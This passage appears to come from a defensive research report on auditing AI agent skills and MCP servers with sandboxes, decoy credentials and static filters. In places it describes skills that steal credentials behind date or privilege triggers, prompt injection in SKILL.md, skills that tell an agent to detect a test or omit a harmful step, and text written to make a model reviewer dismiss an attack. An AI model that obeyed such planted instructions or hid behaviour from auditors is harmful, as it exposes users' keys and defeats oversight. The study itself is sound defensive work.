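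Of the 33 servers that ran successfully in this deeper test, 12 returned at least one decoy. One of these had only repeated the caller's own text, probably in an error message, which is normal behaviour. But another returned a value from its environment settings, where programs often keep access keys, so it would have exposed a real key to the model.

Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, compared static and dynamic checks on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Their dynamic check runs a server in a container, sends it hostile inputs (such as a file path that leads outside the permitted folder) and records its system calls. It flagged all nine, while the static check flagged two.

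The comparison provides little evidence about obfuscation because the static check could read only Python code and function descriptions. It flagged both Python servers and missed seven servers, all written in JavaScript. The sandbox could watch any server that ran, whatever its language, but a static tool that supported JavaScript might have done as well.

The nine out of nine result is also weaker than it looks, because the test included no safe servers, so a check that flagged everything would have done equally well. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to a name that imitated another server's. The check may have been reacting to something JavaScript servers have in common, such as the way they start, in which case a harmless one could have scored about the same.

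Huang, Tang and colleagues used a more demanding procedure, with a harmless call for comparison. They first infer which files a function needs for its stated purpose and plant a decoy credential elsewhere. To confirm a flaw, they need three results:

1. Without file restrictions, a hostile call makes the server return the decoy.
2. With access restricted to the files it needs, the server still handles an ordinary call correctly.
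3. Under the same restrictions, the hostile call no longer returns the decoy.

The second result guards against a policy so strict that it stops the server from working at all. The researchers confirmed 150 flaws this way, using other evidence in place of the returned decoy for 14 of them. One flaw was in Anthropic's server for the version-control system Git. A function for adding files to the next saved version accepted files from outside the project. Its response contained no secret, but a second function, which displays pending changes, then returned the file's contents. A test that called each function separately would have missed the leak. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

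These were unintentional flaws in legitimate servers that an attacker could exploit through an agent. Decoys can also expose deliberately malicious servers, but such a server can send a stolen key straight to its author instead of returning it in a response, so the auditor has to watch the network as well. If the server is remote, the auditor can't plant decoy files on it or watch its traffic with other machines, and can only compare the requests sent with the responses received.

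## What a sandbox fails to observe

A sandbox can record harm only if the harm happens during the run. When Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on real malicious skills, they looked for the cause of every miss. In most cases, the agent read the harmful instruction but did not follow it. Some skills needed something the sandbox lacked, such as a working server, an access key or an account, and a few ran past the 900-second limit.

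Ji and colleagues attribute the misses involving unfollowed instructions to the nature of language and the other misses to engineering constraints. They conclude that none is a flaw in SkillDetonate's design. This is fair, since the records were accurate, but in each case the auditor still gets a clean record for a malicious skill.

### Code and instructions that never run

Most programs contain far more code than any single run uses. In *Does Every Second Count?*, Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (2021) ran 86,019 malicious and 14,014 benign Windows programs for up to 15 minutes each. A single run typically executed between 10% and 40% of a program's code. Much of the unexecuted code probably handles errors or provides features that nobody requested, but the run doesn't show what it does.

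Skills have branches in their instructions as well as in their code, and the agent follows a branch only if it judges that the condition holds. Some skill authors deliberately make these conditions narrow. Liu and colleagues describe a skill called Stealth Ops that downloads a second payload only when it has administrator rights, on a production machine, outside working hours. A sandbox that imitates a developer's laptop and runs during the day would meet none of these conditions.

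A missing program or service can have the same effect. Blackmoon, a banking trojan in Küchler and colleagues' collection, tries to insert its code into certain other programs. None of those programs was running in the sandbox, so Blackmoon stopped. Auditors of skills can provide stand-ins, like the fake Gmail command that Lan and Xiao used. But a stand-in returns only the responses the auditor prepared, and it can't supply a payload that exists only on the attacker's server.

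Connecting the sandbox to the real internet would let a tool receive its payload, but it would also let the tool attack other people's machines. Liu and colleagues recorded outgoing traffic without forwarding it. This was safer, but a skill that needed a reply from its author's server would not have received one.

### The 413 unconfirmed skills

Liu and colleagues ran each suspicious skill three to five times, with a limit of 60 seconds. To estimate how many malicious skills the team had missed, two researchers reviewed a random tenth of the 4,130 skills it had not confirmed as malicious.

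| What the reviewers found | Share | Approximate number of skills |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers that did not fire within 60 seconds | 93.2% | 385 |
| Legitimate security tools | 4.9% | 20 |
| Attacks that need more than one session | 1.9% | 8 |

Nobody observed what those 385 skills do when their conditions hold, so the 93.2% doesn't measure how many skills were malicious. An unfired trigger doesn't show that a skill is malicious, because ordinary software also contains many conditions, such as code that runs only on Windows or only when a file is missing.

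The paper describes the unconfirmed skills inconsistently. One appendix labels them all "dormant malware", while another lists the number of dormant threats among them as unknown. The second description fits the evidence better. If the label were right, about 95% of the skills the static scan flagged would be malicious. Yet the reviewers confirmed only 21% of the skills that set off a warning at runtime, where they had behaviour to examine.

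The 1.9% of skills that store a payload in one session and run it in a later one are firmer evidence of missed attacks. Liu and colleagues extrapolate to about 78 such skills among the 4,130, which would raise the 157 they confirmed by about half. The estimate rests on eight cases, so the true number could be anywhere from about 35 to 155. Finding these skills takes several sessions in the same environment, because resetting the sandbox after each session erases the stored payload.

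### What repetition can and cannot do

Language models don't respond identically every time, so an agent may follow a harmful instruction in one run and ignore it in the next. If the harm appears in a single run with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, this is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

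| Chance of harm in one run | 1 run | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row applies when the trigger condition is never met. For the version of calendar-export with a date trigger, *p* is zero on every day except the last of the month, however often the auditor repeats the run.

Averages can hide this problem. Suppose that half of 100 malicious skills cause harm in 30% of runs, and the other half never do because the sandbox lacks a service they need. Five runs would catch about 42 of the skills, and no number of runs would catch more than 50. But the average rate of harm is 15%, and using that in the formula gives estimates of 56 skills caught after five runs and 96 after 20.

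Repeated runs are therefore more useful if the auditor changes something each time. Ji and colleagues suggest varying the wording of the request, and the auditor can also vary the date, files and available accounts. At SkillDetonate's average of 153 seconds, five runs take about 13 minutes per skill.

### When the agent declines

The result of a run also depends on which agent carries it out. Chen and colleagues had two models run malicious skills in a container with decoy credentials. The decoy credentials leaked in 1 of 150 runs (0.7%) with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 12 of 236 (5.1%) with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

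Claude and Gemini were tested on different sets of skills, and Chen and colleagues call the comparison preliminary. They tested Claude on 150 skills with attacks in code, then tested Gemini on an expanded set of 266 that also included prompt injection and attacks on the host system. Thirty of the 266 failed to run. Two of Gemini's leaks came from the prompt-injection skills. On attacks in code alone, Gemini leaked the decoy in 10 of about 179 runs, or 5.6%. The test is some evidence that Claude was more cautious than Gemini, but it doesn't establish by how much.

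All these skills were malicious, so the low rates for both models matter more to an auditor than the gap between them. An auditor who accepted only a leaked decoy as proof would have missed 149 of 150 skills with Claude and 224 of 236 with Gemini. Many of the attacks had other aims, such as running a program from a remote server, and other evidence might have exposed them. But the 28 skills in the test set that were built to steal data produced only one of Gemini's leaks.

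Claude's output mentioned the threat in 69% of runs, against 30% for Gemini on attacks in code. Outright refusals were much rarer, and Claude more often flagged a danger but still carried out part of the task. Chen and colleagues identified these cases by searching for words such as "malicious" and "credential", so some may have been harmless remarks. Still, an auditor who read the agent's output would have learned much more than one who checked only for the decoy.

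A cautious agent protects its own user, but in a sandbox it can hide a tool's malicious behaviour from the auditor. If the agent skips calendar-export's instruction to attach the key and doesn't report it, the auditor sees an ordinary export and may pass the skill. Someone with a less cautious agent then installs it and loses the key. A clean run therefore depends on the agent as well as the tool. SkillDetonate uses the open-source agent OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, and auditors can replace both. They could test with the agents their users have, and with at least one that follows instructions more readily.

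### Longer runs

Extending the time limit is the simplest remedy. Küchler and colleagues submitted a harmless test program to online analysis services, and 32 sandboxes ran it. Most ran it once, for between 30 seconds and four minutes.

Research on ordinary malware suggests that little is lost with these short limits. In Küchler and colleagues' 15-minute runs, 98% of the code that executed did so within the first two minutes. *Optimizing sandbox execution time to improve cyber threat intelligence collection* (Higher Education Press, 2026) reports that more than 90% of the useful information from 111,747 malware samples appeared within three minutes. The chance of learning anything new was 9.2% after three minutes and still 5.6% after ten.

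The 98% figure leaves out code that never ran. Programs that finished within a minute had executed 19% of their code on average, and those still running after 15 minutes had executed 26%. Running a program for longer does little to trigger branches whose conditions don't hold. Küchler and colleagues also excluded 8,402 malicious samples that showed too little activity, which would include any that recognised the sandbox and stopped at once.

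Network contacts appear more slowly. In a 2011 experiment cited by Küchler and colleagues, Rossow and colleagues ran malware for up to an hour and saw only 23.6% of the contacted addresses in the first five minutes. An auditor looking for an undisclosed address, like the second one in calendar-export, may therefore have more reason to wait than one who is only classifying known kinds of malware.

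Some malware pauses before it acts. About 3% of the malicious samples in Küchler and colleagues' study slept for more than three minutes. A sandbox can skip such pauses by shortening the requested delay, as four of the 32 sandboxes did. This doesn't help if the program waits in another way or is triggered by a date next month.

These limits don't transfer directly to skills, because an agent spends much of a run waiting for its model to respond. SkillDetonate's average run would exceed a two-minute limit. Liu and colleagues' 60-second limit was short even for analysing ordinary malware.

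### Tools that act differently under observation

Some malware checks for signs of an analysis system and behaves harmlessly when it finds them. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) cites measurements that 40% to 80% of modern malware uses at least one evasive technique. The share that escapes any particular sandbox may be lower, since a program's check can fail to recognise the system it is in. Küchler and colleagues cite a 2014 finding by the security company Symantec that 18% of samples would not run in a virtual machine. All these figures concern conventional malware. Ji and colleagues discuss the same behaviour in skills as a threat but don't measure it.

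One way to find such malware is to run it in several environments and compare the results. For *BareCloud*, Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel (2014) ran each program on three analysis systems and on an ordinary physical computer with no monitoring software (*bare metal*). If a program is active on the physical computer and quiet elsewhere, it has probably recognised the analysis systems, and the auditor doesn't need to know how. BareCloud detected 5,835 evasive programs among 110,005 (5.3%). This isn't an estimate for malware in general, because Kirat and colleagues had used a quick first test to select programs likely to react to their environment.

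In earlier work, Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel analysed 42 samples that showed no malicious behaviour in virtual or emulated machines. All 42 showed it when run on a physical computer. The researchers had picked samples they knew hid their behaviour, so the result shows that testing on physical hardware works but not how often auditors need it.

Running a tool on bare metal reveals much less detail, because with no monitoring software on the machine, the auditor sees only network traffic and changes to the disk. For calendar-export, the record would show the connection to the second address but not the script opening the key file. If the script encrypted the key before sending it, the auditor might not be able to tell what had left the machine. Marker-based tracking like SkillDetonate's is impossible, because it needs software that intercepts the file access. The auditor must also restore the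 whole machine after each run. Kirat and colleagues reduced this work by keeping the disks on a remote server, where they could recreate a clean copy quickly.

A program can also behave differently in different environments for innocent reasons. It may make random choices, need software that only one machine has, or get a different answer from a web service. Kirat and colleagues suggest running the same sample several times in the same environment to measure how much its behaviour varies by chance.

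This problem is worse for skills because an agent can respond differently to the same skill from one run to the next. Suppose an agent follows a harmful instruction in 30% of runs, whatever the environment. If an auditor runs the skill once in each of two identical sandboxes, the results will differ with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. A single difference between a sandbox and a physical machine is therefore weak evidence that the skill detected the sandbox, and the auditor would need several runs in each.

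A less demanding approach is to make the sandbox more realistic and vary it. Kirat and colleagues added documents, browser history and saved logins to their machines, and saw malicious behaviour that a bare installation would not have revealed. Auditors of skills can also vary the date, the operating system and the user's privileges, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Three dates, two operating systems, two privilege levels and two sets of accounts make 24 environments, which would take about an hour per skill at SkillDetonate's average speed. Even then, the runs would cover only the conditions that the auditor thought of.

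Making a sandbox resemble a real machine may not be enough to expose a harmful skill, because a skill can influence the agent as well as inspect the computer. Ji and colleagues warn that a skill could include instructions for the agent to judge whether it is in a test, or text that persuades it to leave out the harmful step. But this text has to reach the agent, so an auditor who keeps a full record of what the agent read may find it.

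### Forcing the hidden path

An auditor can override a tool's check instead of guessing which condition it tests. *X-Force* (Peng, Deng and colleagues, 2014) does this for compiled programs. It first runs the program normally, with random values for any missing inputs. It then repeats the run and forces selected conditions to come out the other way. Forced programs often use data they never set up, which would normally crash them, so X-Force allocates memory as needed to keep them running.

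A version of X-Force for scripts could make calendar-export take its "last day of the month" branch on any day, and the sandbox would record the theft. When Peng and colleagues ran X-Force on real malware, it revealed malicious behaviour that human analysts had missed.

Trying every combination of conditions is impractical because a program with 20 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million. X-Force therefore forces only a few conditions in each run. Forcing one or two of the 20 takes at most 210 runs, but might not reach a payload behind three separate checks. Küchler and colleagues consider methods that explore many paths too slow for services that analyse large numbers of samples.

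Forced runs also give weaker evidence than ordinary ones, because they may follow a path that could never occur, such as code behind a debugging option that the author permanently switched off. Invented inputs can distort the details too. If calendar-export needed a value from a server to decode its second address, X-Force would supply a random value and the script might contact a meaningless address. The auditor would still learn that the code sends the key somewhere, but would have to check whether the condition for doing so can ever be met.

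Sui and colleagues automated a more selective method in a system called ABLE. It works on malware that stops early in a sandbox:

1. A language model reads the record of the run and looks for the check that made the program stop.
2. The model writes a YARA rule that recognises this check, with an action for the sandbox to take there, such as skipping it.
3. ABLE corrects errors in the rule's format and runs the malware again with the rule in place.
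4. If the program still stops early, ABLE gives the model information about the failure and asks for a new rule.

The password stealer StealC, for example, quits if it is run after an expiry date written into its code. In an ordinary sandbox, an expired copy never contacts its operator's server. When Sui and colleagues had the sandbox skip the date check, the expired copy contacted the server.

ABLE succeeded on 79% of 334 malware samples, and 29.5% of the successes needed at least one round of revision. Success meant that the rule matched and the program ran further than before, which is easier than revealing the payload. ABLE also identified 47% more malware families than existing analysis platforms, which is evidence that the extra progress was useful. The experiments took 13,778 sandbox runs, about 41 per sample, but they compared four language models, so a single audit should need fewer.

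Countering a program's evasion checks while it runs also slows the program down. *Decoding the Secrets* measured this for 1,000 evasive samples, using a tool that handles common evasion techniques. Running time rose by 125% on average and by up to 206%. The tool couldn't handle 64-bit Windows programs, so the study covered only 32-bit malware.

ABLE's approach would not find the date trigger in calendar-export. The script completes a normal export and exits as expected, so the record contains no suspicious early exit for the language model to trace back to a check.

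X-Force and ABLE don't address the most common cause of SkillDetonate's misses, which is an agent deciding not to follow a sentence in the skill, because that decision isn't a condition in the program's code. Ji and colleagues propose training a special agent to follow every branch of a skill's instructions, as X-Force does with code. This agent would have the same weakness as forced execution, because the auditor would have to decide whether any ordinary agent would do what it did. For example, when asked to export a calendar, it might also follow the skill's uninstall instructions and delete a folder.

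## Running a static filter before the sandbox

SkillDetonate takes an average of 153 seconds per skill, so a single machine would need about 177 days to run 100,000 skills once each, and more than two years to run each one five times. Large audits therefore usually begin with a *static filter*, a fast static scan that selects tools for slower checks. The filter saves most of the sandbox time, but the sandbox cannot catch a malicious tool that the filter clears, because it never runs that tool.

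### From 98,380 skills to 157

The study by Liu and colleagues illustrates both effects. Their filter searched for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that collects access keys or downloads and runs a script. It also used GPT-5.2 to check each SKILL.md for hidden or manipulative instructions. A single match sent a skill to the sandbox.

| Stage | Skills | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from two registries | 98,380 | |
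| Matched a pattern in the static filter | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Set off a warning at runtime | 762 | 17.8% |
| Confirmed as malicious by two reviewers | 157 | 20.6% |

Each flagged skill ran three to five times for up to 60 seconds per run, so testing them took at most 15 days of machine time, whereas testing the whole collection could have taken 342 days. But the two researchers confirmed only about 21% of the runtime warnings, so they examined roughly five skills for each malicious one they found.

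The filter cleared the other 94,093 skills, and Liu and colleagues ran only about 160 of them, to build a test set. Their estimate of missed attacks doesn't cover the cleared skills, because they based it on a sample of skills that the filter had flagged. The 157 confirmed skills are therefore a minimum, and the study doesn't measure how much higher the true number is.

In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and ran all but three in a sandbox, regardless of the scan results. The static check flagged 303 skills as threats and the sandbox check flagged 44, but both flagged only 11. Running only the 303 statically flagged skills would have avoided 95% of the sandbox runs but missed 33 of the 44 skills flagged at runtime.

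A language model assigned those 33 flags after reading the record of each run, and they do not confirm that the skills are malicious. The flags covered only three kinds of threat, two of which were already known to cause false alarms. Most skills ran only once, without a comparison run to show what the agent would have done anyway. The result is stronger evidence that the two checks detect different things than that a filter would have let 33 attacks through.

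### What the 99.6% precision measures

Liu and colleagues report a precision of 99.6% for their pipeline. The makeup of the test set accounts for the gap between this figure and the 21% survival rate. They drew its 150 malicious skills from the 157 that the pipeline had already confirmed. They drew its 150 benign skills at random from those that the filter had cleared, then read and ran each one, replacing 12 on which they disagreed.

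The test therefore left out the hardest cases, the 605 skills whose runtime warnings the reviewers did not confirm. The benign skills in the test had matched none of the filter's patterns, so a pipeline that starts with the same filter should have cleared nearly all of them without running them, which made a high score almost guaranteed.

The reported precision of 99.6% is also slightly too high. The paper gives an average of 0.6 false positives per fold across five folds, which makes 3 among the 150 benign skills. Even if the pipeline caught every malicious skill, its precision would be 150 out of 153, or 98%. Using 0.6 as the total number of false positives gives the reported 99.6%.

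The claimed 90-fold improvement over static scanning has a larger problem, because it rests on precision figures from two different collections. Liu and colleagues compare their 99.6%, measured on a test set that is half malicious, with at most 1.1% for Cisco's scanner. A scanner that flagged everything in that test set would reach 50%, so the 1.1% must come from a collection in which malicious skills are much rarer. The fairer figure for the pipeline is its 21% precision on real registries before human review.

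The registries later removed all 157 skills, which supports the judgement that they were malicious. The removals do not show whether any of the skills that the filter cleared were also malicious.

### Recall and cost in series

When a sandbox runs only what a filter flags, the two checks are in series, and a malicious tool has to be caught twice. Let *F* be the filter's recall and *S* the sandbox's recall on the malicious tools that the filter passes to it. Then

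recall in series = *F* × *S*

The filter examines every tool and the sandbox only the flagged ones. If the filter costs *c*₁ per tool, the sandbox costs *c*₂, and the filter flags a share *q* of all tools, then

mean cost = *c*₁ + *q* × *c*₂

No study has measured all of these quantities on one set of skills, so this example combines figures from two. Chen and colleagues report that SkillsMetric has a recall of 62%, flags 1.75% of skills and scans 142 skills a second. Ji and colleagues report that SkillDetonate has a recall of 87% and takes 153 seconds per skill. If SkillDetonate runs only on the skills SkillsMetric flags, and the two checks err independently, their combined recall is 0.62 × 0.87, or 54%. The mean time is 0.007 + 0.0175 × 153, or about 2.7 seconds per skill.

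Suppose instead that the auditor runs both checks on every tool and flags it if either check does. A malicious tool then escapes only if both miss it, so

recall in parallel = 1 − (1 − *F*) × (1 − *S*)

This gives a recall of 1 − 0.38 × 0.13, or 95%, at the full 153 seconds per tool. The sandbox alone would reach 87% in the same time. In this illustration, filtering first cuts the time by 98% and lowers recall by 33 percentage points compared with the sandbox alone.

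The filter's flag rate and recall are both uncertain. The 1.75% flag rate comes from a scan of SKILL.md files without their scripts. On the labelled test set, SkillsMetric flagged about 4.8% of the benign skills, and at that rate the mean time would be 7.4 seconds. The best outside scanner that Zhuang and colleagues tested had 55% recall, and with it the recall of the filter and sandbox in series would drop to 48%.

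The calculation also assumes that the two checks are independent, but the error this can introduce is limited. With fixed recalls of 62% and 87%, recall in series, where both checks must catch a tool, lies between 49% and 62%. Recall in parallel, where either check is enough, lies between 87% and 100%. The two figures always add up to 149%, because each extra tool that both checks catch raises recall in series and lowers recall in parallel by the same amount.

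Checks that read the same text tend to miss the same attacks. *SkillScreen* (Huang, Quan et al., 2026) trained a small language model to score SKILL.md files and compared it with GPT-5.5 on 1,500 malicious skills. The small model missed about 66 and GPT-5.5 missed 419. If their errors were independent, about 18 skills would have escaped both models, but at least 33 did. Several of these had no malicious evidence in SKILL.md. A sandbox uses different evidence, so its misses should overlap less with a filter's, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

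A filter's findings can also improve sandbox testing by showing what to try. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, scanned 10,121 MCP servers for flaws that an attacker could exploit, including flaws that appear only when an agent calls several functions in a certain order. They tested 150 of the 27,123 resulting reports by hand in a sandbox and confirmed 124. In the 19 confirmed cases that needed a sequence of calls, they also tried the final call alone, and it never had the harmful effect. Without the static report, a sandbox test might have called each function separately and found nothing. These were flaws in honest servers, and the study doesn't show what the static stage missed.

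### When disguised tools reach the filter

The filter's recall can fall much further if authors disguise their tools, as one scanner's did in Ji and colleagues' tests, to 10%. SkillDetonate's hardly changed, so with *F* at 10% and everything else as before, the results are:

| Arrangement | Filter recall 62% | Filter recall 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, then sandbox | 54% | 9% |
| Sandbox on everything | 87% | 87% |
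| Both on everything, flag on either | 95% | 88% |

The sandbox performs as well in the last column as in the first. But when it runs after a static filter, it never receives nine out of ten of the disguised tools. Ji and colleagues recommend static scanning as a lightweight pre-filter but warn against using it to decide which tools to trust. Those two roles are hard to separate in a series pipeline, because any tool the filter clears goes to users without another check.

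An auditor can avoid this by reversing the rule, so that the filter blocks what it flags and the slower check examines what the filter clears. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) tested scanners in this order on 60 pairs of skills, with a language model as the second check. The static stage of Cisco's scanner missed 66.7% of the harmful skills and SkillSpector's missed 46.7%, leaving those for the second check to find.

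The reversed order has the same recall as flagging on either check. But if the second check is a sandbox, this order would save almost no time, because 98% of tools would still need a run of about 150 seconds each. It also blocks harmless tools that the filter flags, without a second check. SkillSpector's static stage withheld 45% of the harmless skills in the same test. Truong-Le and colleagues instead weigh static and runtime evidence together, so neither check filters for the other.

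### When malicious tools are rare

Filtering first results in low recall, but it saves time and greatly reduces the number of false alarms that people have to review. Liu and colleagues confirmed 0.16% of their collection as malicious. At that rate, a marketplace of 100,000 tools would contain 160 malicious ones. The next table applies the same borrowed figures to a marketplace of that size, using SkillDetonate's false-positive rate of 2% and assuming independent errors.

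| Arrangement | Malicious tools caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 99 | 1,651 | 5.7% |
| Sandbox on everything | 139 | 1,997 | 6.5% |
| Filter, then sandbox | 86 | 33 | 72% |
| Both on everything, flag on either | 152 | 3,615 | 4.0% |

If every tool went through the sandbox, reviewers would have to examine 2,136 tools to find 139 malicious ones, whereas with a static filter first they would examine 119 to find 86. A small team could catch more malicious tools with the filter, because it would not get through 2,000 alarms. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, reached a similar conclusion from simulated attacks on a large company, where the limit was analysts' time rather than computing power. When the simulated company was ten times larger and the analysts could still handle only ten false alarms a day, the share of attacks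 found within that limit fell by half.

The 72% is too optimistic because it assumes that the sandbox raises false alarms on only 2% of the benign tools that the filter passes to it. Ji and colleagues measured the 2% on a general set of benign skills. A filter selects tools that read credentials, run commands and contact servers, and these tools are also the most likely to set off a sandbox. In Liu and colleagues' study, 605 of the 4,130 flagged skills that they did not confirm as malicious (about 15%) set off a runtime warning. This rate is more realistic for filtered tools, although some of the 605 may have been malicious but dormant, and the study used a different sandbox.

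| Benign tools that the filter flags | Sandbox false-positive rate 2% | Sandbox false-positive rate 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65% (SKILL.md only) | 72% | 26% |
| 4.8% (labelled test set) | 47% | 11% |

The 26% is close to the 21% that Liu and colleagues observed. The precision of detectors of hijacked agents also depends on which harmless cases a test includes. When attacks made up 2% of cases, one detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) had a precision of 12% if the harmless cases were ordinary and 4% if they were difficult.

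Filtering first still produces far fewer alarms than running the sandbox on every tool. But an auditor who planned for 72% precision and got 11% would have to review about 800 tools instead of 119.

### Lowering the threshold

The simplest way to recover lost recall is to make the filter flag more tools. Huang, Quan and colleagues measured the trade-off. They tested their model on attack types absent from its training data, and separately on skills from unfamiliar sources. The last two columns of the table add a hypothetical sandbox that has 87% recall and takes 153 seconds per run.

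| Test | Filter recall | Benign skills flagged | Recall in series | Mean sandbox time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attacks, default threshold | 95.6% | 3.3% | 83% | 5 s |
| New attacks, lower threshold | 99% | 22.6% | 86% | 35 s |
| New sources, default threshold | 97.3% | 36.0% | 85% | 55 s |
| New sources, lower threshold | 99% | 50.5% | 86% | 77 s |

On new attacks, the lower threshold multiplies sandbox time by seven and raises the combined recall of filter and sandbox by three points. The sandbox misses 13% of what it receives, so the last few points of filter recall add little. An auditor at that stage would do better to spend the time on more varied runs of the same tools. With SkillsMetric's recall of 62%, the filter misses more than the sandbox does, and a lower threshold could help much more. Chen and colleagues don't report recall at lower thresholds.

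Some filters have thresholds that an auditor cannot adjust finely. The general-purpose language models that Huang, Quan and colleagues tested gave only 13 to 60 distinct probabilities. The first threshold with 99% recall flagged 87% to 100% of the benign skills on new attacks, so it cleared few or none of them.

The table also shows that the flagged share depends strongly on where the tools come from. In an extreme case, Canale found that a filter for Windows programs would have sent 0.09% of benign programs to the sandbox if they were built with familiar development tools, but 29.9%, about 330 times as many, if they were built with a set of tools absent from its training data. An auditor who sizes a sandbox for the usual flagged share therefore needs a plan for when a new framework becomes popular. Without one, the queue grows, or somebody raises the threshold and recall drops.

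Some pipelines use two thresholds. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector in which a static model scores each file. Files below a lower cut-off are labelled benign, files above an upper cut-off are labelled malicious, and only those in between go to the sandbox. This saved considerable computing time with a marginal loss of detection on ordinary samples. Ponte and colleagues also found that it increased the attack surface, since an attacker can keep a malicious file out of the sandbox by getting its score below the lower cut-off. The average detection rate on existing malware doesn't reveal this weakness.

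### Running unreadable tools

A filter's score is least informative when the filter couldn't read the tool, so an auditor can send such tools to the sandbox regardless of score. *RuntimeTickets* is stricter and withholds any skill whose static analysis is incomplete. Running a tool in the sandbox uses more resources than refusing it, but gives an honest author with an unusual file a chance to pass.

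The time added by sandbox runs depends on what counts as unreadable. Pandey and colleagues found content that they could not inspect in 22 of 6,309 skills, and running all 22 would add about half a second to the mean time per tool. An auditor might also want to run every tool that fetches outside software. But 2,830 of the same skills (45%) relied on at least one outside component without specifying its version, which lets the component's developer change what users get. Running all of those would add about 69 seconds per tool. A narrower rule, such as running tools that download and execute a program from an unfamiliar site, would add less time.

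Suppose a filter recognises only 10% of disguised tools as malicious but finds unreadable content in 80% of the others. Sending both groups to the sandbox, instead of only the first, would raise the recall in series from 9% to 71%. The benefit disappears for tools whose authors rewrote them in readable text, because they contain no unreadable content for the filter to find.

### Running cleared tools at random

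Random runs can reach those tools. If the sandbox also runs a share *r* of the tools that the filter clears, the recall becomes

*F* × *S* + (1 − *F*) × *r* × *S*

If *S* is the same for cleared tools, running 2% of them in the sandbox would raise recall in the illustration from 53.9% to 54.6%, but would more than double the mean time, from 2.7 to 5.7 seconds. This is an inefficient way to catch individual tools.

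Random sampling works better against campaigns. If a filter had cleared all 85 of the template publisher's skills in Liu and colleagues' study, a random 2% sample would still have had an 82% chance of including at least one. If running it in the sandbox exposed the theft, the auditor could search the marketplace for the template's 26 identical lines and find the rest.

Random checks also measure what a filter misses, but for rare attacks this takes a very large sample. Pandey and colleagues read 140 randomly chosen benign-rated skills in full and found no missed threat. At the 95% confidence level, at most about 2.1% of their benign-rated skills were therefore threats, or about 126 of 5,971. Liu and colleagues' 150 benign test skills give a similar upper bound of 2% for the 94,093 cleared ones. That would still be up to 1,860 malicious skills, almost twelve times the number they confirmed.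 This bound holds only if none of the 12 replaced skills was malicious.

In the marketplace of 100,000, the filter would clear about 98,250 tools, of which about 61, or one in 1,600, would be malicious. A sandbox with 87% recall would need to run about 5,600 of the cleared tools, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of catching at least one malicious tool. This would take ten days of machine time and raise about 110 false alarms. An auditor can realistically do this once or twice a year to test the filter, and can then add rules for any malicious behaviour found.

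### A language model between filter and sandbox

Adding a language model between the filter and the sandbox can make a low flagging threshold practical. The model reviews what the filter flags and discards the obvious false alarms, and the sandbox runs the rest. Chen and colleagues propose such a pipeline around SkillsMetric. A model would review skills that score above the flagging threshold of 25, the pipeline would automatically block those above 45, and a sandbox would be the last layer. They expect the model review to cost about a fiftieth as much as reviewing every skill, because the model would see only about 2% of them.

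They have not tested the full pipeline. The automatic block looks unwise because most of the highest-scoring skills they inspected were legitimate security tools. It would have stopped about 400 of the public skills they scanned, or 0.3%. The later layers also cannot catch the 38% of malicious skills that scored below 25.

To avoid that last problem, Hou and Yang (2026), in *SkillSieve*, set the first threshold of their pipeline low. The pipeline has three layers and never runs a skill:

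1. Static rules give each skill a score from 0 to 1, and skills below 0.3 pass as safe.
2. A language model answers four separate questions about each remaining skill: whether its instructions match its stated purpose, whether it needs the permissions it uses, whether it hides anything, and whether its files agree with each other. A weighted score below 0.4 clears the skill.
3. Three different models vote. If they disagree, they read each other's arguments and vote again. A skill that two of the three then call safe still goes to a person, and the pipeline holds it as malicious in the meantime.

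The first layer processed 49,592 ClawHub skills in 31 minutes on a $440 single-board computer and passed 13.86% of them to the models. Hou and Yang calculate the mean cost with a formula like the one above, extended by one layer. The models cost roughly 4 cents for each skill they receive, which averages about 0.6 cents across all skills. Hou and Yang measured accuracy on 55 malicious and 335 benign skills.

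| After layer | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Static rules | 34% | 100% | 32% |
| 2. Four questions | 66% | 100% | 8% |
| 3. Three-model vote | 91% | 95% | 1.5% |

The first layer's perfect recall is partly due to how Hou and Yang chose the threshold. They set it just below 0.35, the lowest score of any malicious skill in the benchmark, and new malicious skills could score lower. Precision would also be much lower on a real marketplace. If 160 of 100,000 tools were malicious, the full pipeline would raise about 1,490 false alarms and have a precision of 9%. Hou and Yang also acknowledge that none of the three layers can inspect code fetched at runtime.

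A sandbox could run after the second layer. Sending everything the first layer flags straight to SkillDetonate would take an average of about 21 seconds per tool. On the benchmark, the second layer cleared about three-quarters of the first layer's false alarms. If it did the same on a marketplace, the sandbox would receive under 4% of skills and the average would fall to about 6 seconds, plus less than a second for the model.

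That saving depends on the model not clearing malicious tools, and Canale's results are less encouraging than Hou and Yang's. In Canale's simulations, a language model that reviewed security alerts dismissed 90% of the false alarms, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks. Attackers could raise the share of attacks dismissed by writing innocent explanations into text the model read, as a skill's author can in SKILL.md. If a model stage dismissed attacks at the rate Canale found, the recall of the filter and sandbox in series would drop from 54% to 30–37%.

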